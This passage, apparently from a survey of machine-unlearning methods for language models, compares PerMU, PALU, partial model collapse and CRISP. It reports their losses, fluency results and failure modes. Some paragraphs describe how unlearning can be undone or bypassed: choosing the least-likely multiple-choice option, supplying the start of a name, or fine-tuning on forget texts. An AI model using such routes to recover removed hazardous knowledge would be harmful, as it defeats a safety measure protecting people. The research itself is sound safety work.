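In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang and colleagues build a similar target by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name. The noise shifts the most likely next tokens from facts to words that only fit the grammar or context. Their method, PerMU, subtracts the original distribution from the noisy one and trains the model towards the difference, which lowers the probability of the old answers.

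### Flattening the start of a fact

PALU, the method of Zhai and colleagues, makes predictions less certain at the start of each sensitive phrase. At each position it changes, it minimises

$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K}(z_i - c)^2$$

where the sum covers the $K$ tokens that the original model ranked highest, and $c$ is the average of all the current logits.

Flattening only the most likely token reduced utility almost to zero, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to the probability moving to near-synonyms. Results levelled off when about the $K = 5{,}000$ most likely tokens were flattened, and flattening the whole vocabulary added almost nothing. Changing only one token per phrase also hurt utility, while changing more than three gave no further benefit.

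PALU's loss makes the top candidate words equally likely, so nothing ensures that the chosen word fits. The surrounding grammar should be less damaged because a KL term protects it. Even so, PALU's answers on Llama 2 were less fluent than the retrained model's.

### Training on the model's own answers

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, avoid using the forgotten answers in the loss at all. Repeatedly training a model on its own output narrows what it writes, an effect called model collapse. Their method, partial model collapse, causes this deliberately on forget prompts:

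1. Sample several answers to a forget prompt from the current model.
2. Score each by how little it overlaps with the original model's answer.
3. Pick one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely.
4. Train the model on that answer, together with ordinary training on the retain set.
5. Repeat with fresh samples.

Scholten and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the expected reward converges to its maximum and the variation in reward falls to zero. The proof requires the original model to give some probability to an answer with the maximum reward.

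The theorem guarantees that the answers will differ from the original, but not that they will be readable. A fluent false answer, a refusal and a string of nonsense all earn the full reward if they share no words with the original answer. The trained models produced all three. Their refusals included "The answer is not available", although no one had written a refusal for them. Scholten and colleagues propose adding a coherence score to the reward, which would address this weakness directly.

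Partial model collapse did far less damage to unrelated text than NPO. The researchers measured the probabilities of words from TOFU's forget set in Wikipedia passages. Compared with a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, NPO lowered these probabilities by 0.12 on average, and some words fell from near 1 to 0. With partial model collapse, the average change was about zero. NPO also made correct answers to multiple-choice questions so unlikely that an attacker could sometimes find the forgotten answer by choosing the least likely option.

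### Suppressing selected features

Like RMU, *CRISP* works on activations, but it targets only part of them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features match recognisable concepts, such as viral infection.

CRISP first selects the features that are active on many more tokens in the forget text than in the retain text and whose total activation is also much higher on the forget text. It then trains low-rank adapters to lower these features on forget text while keeping activations on retain text close to the original model's. To protect fluency, a third loss keeps the final layer's activations close to the original model's on 20 sentences that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the subject.

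The experimenters gave each model openings such as "Viral replication requires host cells". The RMU version of Llama 3.1 continued "and the virus the is being played in is is being". ELM wrote "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that." CRISP continued with a readable passage about how viruses use host cells to make proteins. The table gives the average fluency of such continuations on CRISP's scale from 0 to 2.

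| Subject and model | Original | RMU | ELM | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

CRISP damaged the model's writing the least in every row. On biosecurity with Llama, it also removed the most knowledge. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% after RMU and 41.4% after ELM.

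ELM's low biosecurity scores conflict with the results in its own paper, which used different models (Zephyr and Mistral) and different tuning. The CRISP experimenters tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best by forgetting, retain accuracy and MMLU. They did not consider fluency, so they could have chosen a setting that made ELM's output less readable.

### Where selection goes wrong

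Errors in choosing tokens can damage grammar or leave the fact in place. FUNDIAL's rule would suppress "author" in the example sentence because it is a noun. DistilBERT can make the opposite mistake. If it guesses "City" from "Kuwait" and a blank, "City" counts as general and the model is trained to keep it. One learned scorer ordered only 75% of token pairs correctly. CRISP's features also overlap, and one automatically labeled as related to flowers responded to text about viral replication too.

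A fact that spans several tokens is harder to remove. PALU leaves the later tokens of a long name untrained, assuming that a model that cannot start the name will not finish it. If someone supplies the first part, the model could still complete the name. In a field such as virology, the knowledge may not be tied to particular words, and Zhou and colleagues present their method as suppressing particular texts rather than a whole body of hazardous knowledge.

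Sparing most of the text can also leave too much knowledge behind. With a retain loss, the method of Zhou and colleagues lowered a model's score on questions about MUSE's forgotten news articles only from 63.7 to 54.7, while a retrained model scored 31.7. Attention smoothing with ordinary retain training scored 48.0 on the same benchmark, although it recited less of the text word for word than a retrained model did. FUNDIAL almost matched the best method in *Learning What to Forget* on a test of exact recall, but its quality score was less than half as high when a judge also checked reworded questions. Models unlearned with the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested could also still recall paraphrased answers.

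Fine-tuning can also restore some of the removed knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained the ELM version of Zephyr on the forget texts, its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original 64.4%.
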